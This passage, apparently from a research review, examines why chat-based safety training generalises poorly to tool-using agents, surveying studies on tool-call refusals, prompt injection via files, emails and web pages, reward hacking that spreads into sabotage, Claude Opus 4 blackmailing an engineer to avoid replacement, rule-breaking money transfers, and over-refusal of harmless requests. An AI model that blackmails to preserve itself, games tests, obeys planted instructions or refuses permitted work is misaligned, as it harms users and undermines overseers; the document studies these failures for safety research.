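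Another possible explanation is that the task conflicts with refusing. The instruction to call a tool is a competing objective, a term Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt used to explain jailbreaks, and it lowered refusals in Rodríguez and colleagues' experiment. Instructions can also reduce unsafe calls. When Gupta and colleagues added explicit safety reminders, unsafe calls on requests refused in chat fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. Conflict can't be the whole explanation, because refusals also fell when tools were present but the model was instructed to reply in words.

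Giving a model an easy way to refuse can increase refusals of harmful tasks without any training. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5, when given a step for thinking about safety and a tool for refusing, refused more than 90% of the harmful tasks they had never refused before. The models evidently had much of the necessary knowledge but did not use it in the ordinary agent setting. A gap in training could explain this as well as a conflict with the task could, since training on tool prompts might have taught the models to use that knowledge without the added step and tool.

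### Broken rules and planted instructions

Some studies often cited as evidence of the gap between behaviour in chat and behaviour with tools do not test whether models refuse harmful requests. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked two open models to transfer money under a limit of $1,000 per transaction and a rule against splitting larger payments to get round it. The requests were ordinary, such as a $2,000 transfer described as an internal correction.

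In chat, Llama 3.1 70B never broke the rules or advised breaking them. With a transfer tool, it broke or tried to break them in 63% of plain requests and 85% of those with an ambiguous description. In one example, it declined a $2,000 transfer in chat but made two $1,000 transfers with the tool. With the tool, Mistral 7B kept to the rules on plain requests but broke them in 76% of ambiguous ones. In chat, it gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of cases, depending on the kind of request, which is more often than the paper's abstract implies.

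The prompts and rules were identical in both settings, so the tool caused the change. But the comparison is slightly unfair because the agent's task is harder. A chat model that can't transfer money can easily keep to a transfer limit, while the agent has to find the right action for a user who wants the payment made. The violations may reflect poor handling of the conflict between the user's request and the rule, and perhaps limited ability, as much as a loss of trained caution.

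Much newer models can do far better on tasks of this general type. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports that two versions of GPT-5.6 completed 840 runs of office work in July 2026 without ever using a tool that the rules prohibited. The tasks were routine and none involved a harmful request, so this is evidence about following rules, not about refusing.

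Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSAFETY*, ran five models as personal assistants with access to files, email and the web. In each of 120 cases, the user asked for ordinary help, but an attacker had hidden text in a file of working instructions, an email from a trusted sender or a web page. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully carried out the attacker's aim in 40% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 75%, with the other three models in between. Text in the instruction files worked most often, at 69%, followed by emails at 61% and web pages at 38%.

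When a harmful instruction arrives in a document, the user has made no harmful request for the model to refuse, so the model has to recognise that the document contains instructions aimed at it. The researchers conclude that models which refuse harmful requests in chat comply when the instruction arrives indirectly. But all 2,520 of their trials used agents, so they did not measure how behaviour differs from chat.

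Their closer look at Claude Sonnet 4.6 does bear on coverage, because the form of the planted text mattered. The model caught a web page that told it to update a database. But when a similar page gave no instruction and only made the false statement that a security fingerprint did not match, the model accepted the claim and repeated it in a report to a vice-president. This comparison involves only three cases, but it resembles the past-tense attack. The model never forwarded credentials or took a destructive action in tests on the main assistant software, so some of its limits held regardless of how the instruction arrived.

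### Misconduct that no user requested

An agent can also misbehave without a user or attacker asking it to. The best-known experiment on this is in Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025).

The researchers started with a pretrained model and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompts or through additional training documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where the cheats worked. For instance, a model could make the test software skip its tests, and its program would get full marks without solving the problem. This is reward hacking, as in Shen and colleagues' work, except that here a program assigns the score.

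The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. In tests unrelated to the coding tasks, it sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share its developers' aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces a much broader kind.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training with RLHF on chat-like prompts. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the misbehaviour disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests. A developer who tested the model only in chat would not have found the remaining misbehaviour.

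This is more direct evidence about prompts than the refusal studies provide, because the researchers controlled the safety training and knew its prompts resembled chat. It also matches Anthropic's diagnosis of Claude 4, whose safety data came almost entirely from chat.

According to a summary in Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, three remedies worked. They were safety training on more diverse prompts, preventing the cheating, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the cheat is allowed. How much the first remedy shows about coverage depends on how similar the diverse prompts were to the agentic tests. If they were very similar, the result shows that a developer can fill a known gap, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did with past-tense requests, but not how the model would behave in a kind of agentic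 task that the developer had not thought of.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the first half of the experiment, in which cheating leads to wider misconduct. They used four open models and publicly available programming problems. When the prompts described the cheats, all four models learned to use them, even though the prompts also told them not to. When information about the cheats came only from documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

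The wider misconduct was much less consistent. Olmo 7B, one of the most misaligned models, misbehaved in 12.8% of cases on average across six tests. Most of that came from one test, Frame Colleague, where the rate was 65%. No other test exceeded 5.5%. Two of the models also became more misaligned after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found in their experiments.

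Yudelson and Ivanov found even less spread from cheating to wider misconduct when they trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a more varied set of coding tasks and let the models discover the cheats for themselves. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, but training produced essentially no increase in misconduct on the same six tests. Both models do become broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that varied tasks may have taught separate tricks instead of a general disposition, or that the documents used in the other experiments linked cheating with malice in the model's representations.

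Rewarding a model for cheating therefore doesn't reliably make it misbehave elsewhere. These two studies don't show whether chat training would hide such misbehaviour where it does occur. Dubiński and colleagues examined that question using supervised fine-tuning on data in which they knew exactly which part was harmful.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions or to someone who said they were bored on a road trip. When the person said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

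In another experiment, they mixed programming examples containing security flaws with ordinary helpful conversations. When flawed code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when they added an instruction to format the answer like a piece of code, even though the questions still had nothing to do with programming.

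They also tried repairing an already misaligned model, which is closer to what MacDiarmid and colleagues did. They first fine-tuned GPT-4o entirely on flawed code, then on 10,000 helpful conversations with prompts from HH-RLHF. Misaligned answers fell almost to zero on the standard questions and to 0.41% with the code format. Mixing good and bad examples from the start left far more hidden misbehaviour than training on good examples afterwards.

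Dubiński and colleagues think fine-tuning changes a model's general tendencies and also teaches it to behave in a certain way when particular cues appear. Training on ordinary conversations corrects the general tendencies, but those conversations contain few of the cues. If that is right, safety training on customers' chats would not fix faults that depend on something absent from chat, such as a code editor or a list of tools. Tests built from the same chats would miss those faults too.

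The effect can help developers when they train the model in the agentic setting itself. Plaut found that caution taught on tool tasks mostly survived later training for helpfulness on similar tasks.

### Isolating the effect of the prompts

The coding rewards can explain how some misconduct starts. They don't explain the failures to refuse well, since Rodríguez and colleagues changed a model's refusals just by showing it tools, with no further training. Those failures probably have several causes, including the instruction to act and the notation for tools. Both could have this effect because the training prompts didn't include them, so the model never practised refusing when they were present, but tests on finished models can't establish that.

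A researcher has to change the training to isolate the effect of the prompts. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) did this in a small experiment in *Before Retrieval Begins*, fine-tuning seven open models on 80 harmful requests paired with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. None of the examples involved tools. They then gave the models 296 new harmful requests and a tool for fetching a web page that would help with each one.

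In three models, the training reduced harmful calls without making the model much less willing to use the tool for harmless requests:

| Model | Harmful requests that led to a call, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 51% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 85% | 30% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 90% | 28% |

So refusals learned in chat can carry over to tools, and in these cases they did so quite strongly for so few examples. This counts against the idea that a model needs tool prompts to learn any restraint with tools. But in every case, more than a quarter of the harmful requests still led to a tool call. The results for the other four models were unclear because the training also damaged their ordinary use of the tool. Two of them stopped calling it even for harmless requests. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once and call the experiment a pilot.

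Fewer tool calls also don't always mean less harm. Before any of this training, Mistral 7B called the tool for only 8% of harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers from memory to 60% of them.

The experiment doesn't show whether examples with tools work better than chat examples, since 80 more refusals in chat might also have closed the remaining gap. Nawal and colleagues recommend comparing three kinds of training with equal budgets: refusals in text, decisions not to call a tool, and both together. Every version should use the same harmful requests, and the final test should include tools that weren't used in any of the training. If missing prompts are the main cause, the examples with tools should reduce harmful calls more than the same number of chat examples, even with unfamiliar tools. If the examples with tools help only with the tools used in training, developers will have to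 keep adding prompts as agents gain new abilities.

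## Adding the prompts that customers do not supply

A developer who finds a gap in the customers' prompts can add prompts to fill it. The developer then has to decide which gaps to fill, who writes the prompts, how many to add, how much weight to give them and what a good answer looks like. Developers have made these choices since at least 2022, and the choice of answers has often mattered more than the choice of prompts.

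### Separate sets for help and harm

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two sets of data that Anthropic collected. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any task that could be done in text and picked the more helpful of two answers. For the red-team set, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-team comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 red-team comparisons.

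The two sets conflict, and a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. Reward models trained on a mixture learned both sets of preferences, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture.

The proportions of red-team and helpfulness prompts still caused trouble in reinforcement learning. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever users expressed displeasure. The researchers thought declining was an easy way to score well on red-team prompts, while being helpful took longer to learn. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

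The answers caused the rest of the problem. Because the crowdworkers always picked the more harmful reply, their conversations got steadily worse, and the data never contained a good reply to someone who kept making harmful requests. The researchers wanted the model to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". In their next project, *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model criticised and revised its own answers to red-team prompts, producing four revisions for each prompt. They also told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones.

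Crowdworkers are not a broad sample of people either. At one point in the 2022 project, about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data. To get more prompts for reinforcement learning, the researchers showed a language model about ten good human-written requests at a time and had it write more. This added 369,000 prompts to the 137,000 from human conversations, and the policy learned about equally fast from both. Such a method produces more requests of the kinds already in the examples, so it fills a gap only if someone first supplies examples of the missing kind.

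### The shares in open recipes

Few developers publish how much safety data they use, but two recent reports give figures. The counts for Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning come from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reproduces that model's data mix.

| Model and stage | Safety data | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 110,295 of about 2.1 million examples | 5% |
| Olmo 3 Think, preference pairs | 11,881 of 200,000 prompts | 6% |
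| Olmo 3 Think, reinforcement learning | No safety category | – |
| Beam, reinforcement learning for safety and alignment | Fixed weight | 5% |

Safety data makes up a much larger share of Olmo 3's first training stage than sensitive prompts did of InstructGPT's, where they were 0.9%. The later stages still draw on customers' requests, and WildChat supplied 40,701 of the 200,000 preference prompts in *Olmo 3*, more than any other source.

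A safety prompt is useful only if the training rewards a safe answer to it. For each preference prompt, Ai2, the institute that built Olmo 3, took the preferred answer from a large Qwen model and the rejected answer from a very small one. This works well for mathematics, where the large model is usually right. But if the large model agreed to write the message to the grandmother and the small one declined, the pair would train the model to comply. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's open data contains samples that teach compliance with unsafe requests, and that results on safety benchmarks got worse during preference training. It is unclear whether the pairing method caused this, but outsiders can investigate because the data is public. Ai2 describes work by the interpretability company Goodfire on finding which training examples cause an unwanted behaviour.

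*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more deliberate design. Its safety tasks include harmful, harmless and borderline requests, so that the model loses reward both for helping with harm and for refusing too much. The developers dropped tasks that the model already handled reliably after supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, but compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later stage reversed most of this, cutting refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raising compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. If each change is measured from the previous stage's result, the model ended with about 3.5% more refusals of harmful requests and 1.6% less compliance with harmless ones than before reinforcement learning.

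### Finding a gap in Claude 4

Developers often discover a gap only when a model misbehaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes early versions that refused harmful requests in most settings but obeyed harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that a business puts before its users' messages. One version, told it was a shopping assistant for the dark web, searched for a seller of weapons-grade nuclear material.

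Anthropic then found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. After it restored the dataset and made several other changes, the final model very rarely obeyed harmful system prompts. This fits the claim that a model is undertrained on kinds of prompt missing from its training data, but it does not isolate the effect of the missing data, which Anthropic does not think was the only cause.

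Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test. It worked as a company's assistant and read emails revealing that the engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It could only accept the replacement or blackmail the engineer, and it chose blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that the new system shared its values.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake, or training for other abilities might have generalised in a harmful way. Safety training might also have covered agentic settings too little, since nearly all the safety data for Claude 4 was ordinary chat without tools. In those settings, the model might fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving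 as AIs in science fiction often do.

The researchers think the gap was largely responsible, based on several kinds of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged a fictional cancer project more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training was partly tied to the character it had practised. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Misconduct also fell during reinforcement learning, but it should have risen if a fault in that training were the cause.

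The last point is weaker than it looks. The runs used only tasks designed to teach harmlessness, so they could not show the effect of reinforcement learning on code, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found that coding rewards can produce misconduct. The stories might also have helped regardless of the original cause. The experiment with names is the most direct evidence for the diagnosis.

### Near-copies of the test and advice to users

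Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on the situation where the model failed. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and a chance to pursue it unethically. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the chance, and used them for supervised fine-tuning of Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows average misconduct over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

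| Training data | Size | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, with good behaviour | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies, with better-reasoned answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting of answers | – | 19% |

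The first set achieved little, although every near-copy showed the AI behaving properly. Selecting transcripts with the reward model did even worse. The researchers believe that the reward model scored such situations unreliably. Other developers had the same difficulty with unfamiliar prompts.

Instructions added while the model was writing, and removed before training, were meant to improve its answers. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about what it was doing, and leave final decisions to people. The model was then more likely to explain why misbehaving would be wrong, whereas in earlier transcripts it often just passed over the chance to misbehave.

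In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect 20% or 25% of the network without human approval, instead of 10%. Claude declines to name a number because the decision belongs to people who know the grid, but it suggests speeding up approval and automating low-risk responses. The model uses no tools, and nobody threatens to replace it.

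The researchers made this data from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should think and act. They split it into sections and had Claude write difficult requests based on each. Claude then improved the requests, answered them, and rewrote the answers to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped improving the requests, misconduct rose to only 2%, within the margin of error. When they skipped rewriting the answers, it rose to 19%, hardly better than with no training.

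Training on advice also seems to have helped outside these tests. On an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, the model trained on advice scored best overall, ahead of those trained on near-copies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on the near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, though the two models differ in many other ways. Once a model has trained on copies of a test, that test can no longer be used to detect the broader problem.

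### Adding tools without using them

Kutasov and colleagues also tested coverage more directly. They took reinforcement learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request in chat and left the user's message unchanged. They added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to some of the tasks. Some of these system prompts tried to make the harmful request seem acceptable. The tools were never useful for the request.

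The model trained on the mixture improved slightly but significantly faster on the misconduct tests than the one trained on plain chat. Because the requests were the same, the difference must come from the added tools or system prompts. This supports the suspicion that models refuse less with tools partly because they were only trained to refuse without them. A developer can get this benefit without building a working simulation for every tool.

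Varied prompts help, but advice data that looks nothing like the test worked as well as a 28-times-larger set of near-copies. These results are compatible if something other than similarity of subject makes training carry over. The near-copies shared the test's setting, while the advice shared the considerations that decide the case: who has the authority, what harm could follow and whether a good goal excuses breaking a rule. An answer that explains these considerations gives the model something to apply elsewhere, whereas an AI that silently passes over an opportunity could be following many different rules.

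Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this ambiguity in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents that explained a preference for some cheeses over others in terms of affordability, and a second copy on documents that explained the same preference in terms of American values. They then fine-tuned both models on the same conversations, which expressed the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first model favoured affordable art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

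The same method reduced misconduct on a test similar to the one that Claude failed. The models were first trained on documents about the desired behaviour, then fine-tuned on data that contained only single exchanges in chat. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither step alone reduced it nearly as much. Fine-tuning on answers that included the model's reasoning, without the documents, left misconduct at 48% and 14%. With enough of this kind of fine-tuning data, though, the newer Qwen model did about as well without the documents, so their main benefit may be to reduce the number of examples needed, by a factor of 10 to 60 in these experiments.

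They also tested whether the documents should give reasons or more rules. Starting from five rules, they added explanations to one version and detailed sub-rules to another of the same length. Both versions reduced misconduct, but explanations did more to stop the models from twisting a safety rule to justify harm. In the older Qwen model, the rate of this behaviour fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with sub-rules.

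### Constitution documents and stories

Anthropic used a similar approach with Claude's constitution. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts, papers and other documents about the constitution, then trained a pretrained model on them before any chat training. To keep the documents varied, Claude first listed about a hundred document types, then split these into several thousand subtypes and wrote several documents for each. A list like this can include anything its writer thinks of, even if no customer has asked for it.

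Training on more than 300 million tokens of documents, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A mixture that emphasised stories about admirable AIs more reduced it from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and they narrated the character's reasons as well as its actions. These models had otherwise received only generic chat training, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.

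The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers do not know why documents teach the constitution better than chat does, or which features of the stories matter.

They note that most of their experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models and that the tests cover only certain kinds of misconduct. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if other training rewards cheating. For a narrow fault, such as weakness to one known jailbreak, they think it sensible to train on the fault directly. That fits the past-tense experiment, where a few hundred examples closed a specific gap. None of their results shows that good reasons in English would produce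 refusals in Tajik.

### The same prompts with different rewards

The Anthropic experiments mostly used supervised fine-tuning. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues ran a related test at OpenAI with reinforcement learning, reported in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They listed fifteen traits, such as honesty and caution about irreversible harm, and twelve subject areas, such as health and law. A language model then wrote realistic conversations, each of which tested a trait in one of these areas and had its own grading criteria.

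They replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement learning mix with these conversations and compared the result with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers had built independently, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The new model also became less deceptive when using tools, although the new data did not target tool use.

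In a stricter version, the 5% contained only conversations about health. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, on programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

The most informative experiment kept the full set of conversations but replaced the reward with a general one for helpfulness and following instructions. The model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the original reward had produced significant gains on seven. The new prompts therefore produced almost no improvement by themselves, and a developer who filled every gap in the prompt set but kept an unsuitable reward might see no benefit.

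Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real traffic. The new model did better on 14 of them, by an average of 3.6 points. The gains therefore extend to customers' requests, but they are smaller there than on the full set of tests.

### The cost in harmless requests

The usual drawback of safety training is over-refusal. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment, refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When the researchers compared only cases where neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals do not explain its better results.

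To measure over-refusal, researchers usually give a model a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and report the compliance rate, the share that it answers. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses five such sets, from 225 prompts in XSTest to 2,052 in PHTest. The rates depend heavily on the set. According to *FalseReject* (2025), the prompts in one popular set, OR-Bench-Hard, were selected because models tend to refuse them. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 refused only 0.07% of the company's own harmless prompts about sensitive subjects. A 20% refusal rate on a difficult set therefore does not mean that a model refuses 20% of customers' requests.

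A model can learn to refuse from a few examples. Lu and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. Very little training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), three models trained only on refusals declined more than 80% of harmless requests after 10 training steps, and two others did so after 30.

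Adding ordinary examples helps, but the best proportion varies. When the share of refusals in that study fell from 30% to 5%, the Arabic model ALLaM's refusals fell from 28.1% to 17.7% on harmless requests, but only from 94.7% to 92.4% on harmful ones. With the same 5% share, another Arabic model, Fanar, refused only 79.0% of harmful requests. Other recipes use quite different mixes. *FalseReject* combines about 12,000 general examples with 1,300 safety-related ones. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) found the best balance with 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples against over-refusal.

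*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, gives reason to doubt such ratios. Over-refusal nearly doubled when the developers added more refusals and the share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Restoring the share fixed most of the problem. But when they varied only that share, from 10% to 60% across six runs, there was no steady trend. Over-refusal was 9.2% at both ends and reached 21.2% in between. With one run at each setting and 184 test prompts, some of this variation is probably chance, and the earlier improvement may have been partly chance too.

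Adding more safety data can also bring diminishing benefits. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that safety gains shrank as the number of examples grew, while over-refusal kept rising. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into training on school mathematics. A few good examples greatly reduced successful attacks, but adding more from the same dataset sometimes made attacks more successful again, and a noisier dataset made the model less safe as its share of the mix grew. The paper suggests that a narrow set of examples may teach the model only a few local patterns of risk.

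### Matching harmless prompts to harmful ones

The choice of harmless examples may matter as much as their number. If every prompt of a certain form is paired with a refusal in training, the model can learn to refuse any prompt of that form. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model only on jailbreak prompts reduced the rate of successful attacks on one benchmark from 11.5% to 2.1–3.1%. But the model then refused 74–84% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 20–22%, and 32–36% of plain harmless prompts, up from 4.5%.

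The form can be as ordinary as length. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that in safety data built in many languages, short requests beginning with words like "Write" or "Explain" appeared almost only with refusals. The developers had a language model turn harmful requests into harmless ones with the same structure, keeping the sensitive words where they sounded natural. The grandmother example could become a request for a text message reminding her never to share her bank password.

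Filling a gap therefore usually takes both harmful and harmless requests in the missing form. If a developer adds refusals in Tajik but no ordinary Tajik conversations, the model could learn to refuse to converse in Tajik at all.

Searching for a good mix takes many training runs, and AI systems can now do some of this work. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, working as a researcher on smaller models, had found fixes for all ten alignment failures it was given. The best fixes also worked on tests Claude had not seen, without reducing the models' other abilities.

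### How a refusal is written

The wording of the refusals affects over-refusal as well. Most safety data puts a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that" before the reasons. In September 2026 Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested what each part of the answer teaches. They trained small pretrained models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests. The requests stayed the same, and only the answers to them changed. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

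| Answers to harmful requests in training | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Harmless prompts answered, OKTest | Harmful prompts answered, two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2%, 2% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 44% | 3%, 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2%, 6% |
| Reasons that name the request | 80% | 72% | 4%, 5% |

The model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon after training with the stock phrase and reasons. When trained with reasons alone, it explained how to do it but still warned against blowing up a house.

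The stock phrase seems to act as a shortcut. Every harmful prompt leads to the same opening words, so the model can learn to produce them whenever it sees a word like "kill" or "shoot". When Kim and Kim added the phrase only to answers about requests containing "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless "shoot" questions fell from 88% to 72%. Questions containing "kill", "steal" or "drug" were hardly affected. But compliance with questions about money dropped from 60% to around 40% whichever word was paired with the phrase.

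Even a friendly fixed opening, "Thank you for asking!", reduced compliance on XSTest from 71% to 44% when placed before the reasons. Using fifteen different refusal phrases resulted in 55% compliance, which was better than using a single phrase but still worse than using none.

Removing the phrase slightly reduces safety. In a Mistral model, compliance with harmful requests rose from at most 1% to 4–6%, and to 6–8% when the reasons named the request. However, on four sets of jailbreak prompts, answers with reasons alone were about as safe as answers with the phrase. Kim and Kim used only supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the effect would survive reinforcement learning.

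Moving the phrase to the end of the answer also helped, raising compliance on XSTest from 39% to 60%. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* also delays the refusal, placing a random-length part of a harmful answer before it to teach models to stop partway. The model learns only from the refusal.

### Weighting rare prompts

Once rare prompts are in the set, a developer can make them count for more. Divide the prompts into groups, and let R_k(π) be the policy's average reward on group k. Ordinary training gives each group a weight equal to its share of the prompts. Reweighting replaces the shares with chosen weights w_k:

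$$\max_{\pi} \sum_k w_k\, R_k(\pi)$$

Worst-group training instead raises the reward of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_k\, R_k(\pi)$$

Suppose 1% of prompts ask for help with fraud, and training could produce one of three policies. The numbers are invented, and higher reward is better.

| Policy | Ordinary requests | Fraud requests | Harmless questions about fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
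| Compliant | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Balanced | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Overcautious | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

When only the first two groups are counted and fraud has 1% of the weight, the compliant policy scores 0.893 and the balanced one 0.879, so training favours the policy that helps fraudsters. At 5%, the balanced policy scores 0.876 and the compliant one 0.865. The balanced policy scores highest at any weight between about 3% and 17%. Above that range, the overcautious policy scores highest, so putting too much weight on safety is also a mistake.

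Worst-group training does not require the developer to choose a weight. It compares the lowest score in each row, which is 0.20 for the compliant policy, 0.80 for the balanced one and 0.86 for the overcautious one, and picks the overcautious policy. The method protects only the groups that have been listed, so its choice can change when the developer adds the harmless questions as a third group. The lowest scores then become 0.20, 0.75 and 0.10, and it picks the balanced policy.

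The algorithm adjusts the weights during training. It starts with equal weights, then multiplies each group's weight by a number that grows with the policy's shortfall from a perfect score on that group. The compliant policy falls short by 0.1 on ordinary requests and 0.8 on fraud. If the multiplier is e raised to the shortfall, one adjustment moves the weights from 50% each to about 33% for ordinary requests and 67% for fraud. Beam's developers dropped tasks that the model had mastered, which is a rougher way to shift training towards the remaining tasks.

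Neither method adds information. If a set has only 31 fraud requests, raising their weight from 0.1% to 5% makes each count fifty times as much, but the model still trains on only 31 wordings and may memorise the answers. No weight can help if a kind of request is missing, or if the model never refuses a request, since GRPO then has no refusal to reinforce.

Worst-group training also depends on comparing rewards between groups, but a reward model's scores are not comparable across prompts. They may be lower for fraud prompts than for summaries even when the model being trained handles both equally well. The algorithm would then keep giving fraud prompts extra weight unnecessarily. The problem is worse when the reward itself is faulty for a group. If the reward model scores every answer in Swahili too low, that group always appears to be the worst, and training gives more and more weight to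 the least reliable scores.

A developer can also change how it rewards the answers to each prompt. The Anthropic researchers suggested in 2022 that punishing bad answers more heavily might improve a model's worst behaviour, but they kept the plain score for simplicity. With a heavier penalty, one harmful answer in a group of sixteen would stand out more, though the reward model would still have to recognise it as harmful.

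## Measuring behaviour on requests too rare to sample

A developer who has added rare prompts to training needs to check whether the model now handles them better. A random sample of customer traffic barely shows the change. Suppose 99.9% of requests are ordinary and the model fails on 1% of them, while the other 0.1% are rare requests on which it fails 60% of the time. The average failure rate is

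$$0.999 \times 1\% + 0.001 \times 60\% = 1.059\%$$

If training cuts the failure rate on the rare requests to 10%, the average failure rate falls only to 1.009%. Cutting ordinary failures from 1% to 0.95% would lower the average by the same amount. The average can also fall when the model gets worse at handling the rare requests. If ordinary failures fell to 0.9% and the model began to fail on every rare request, the average would be 0.999%.

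The developer would have to grade about 640,000 random conversations with each version of the model to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 1.059% from a rate of 1.009%. Twenty rare requests per version would usually be enough to tell 60% from 10%, but the developer would have to find those requests first.

### How many tests are enough

If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

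Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that observing no failures does not mean the failure rate is zero. They cite a 2025 study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded work in 2,800 attempts. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 900.

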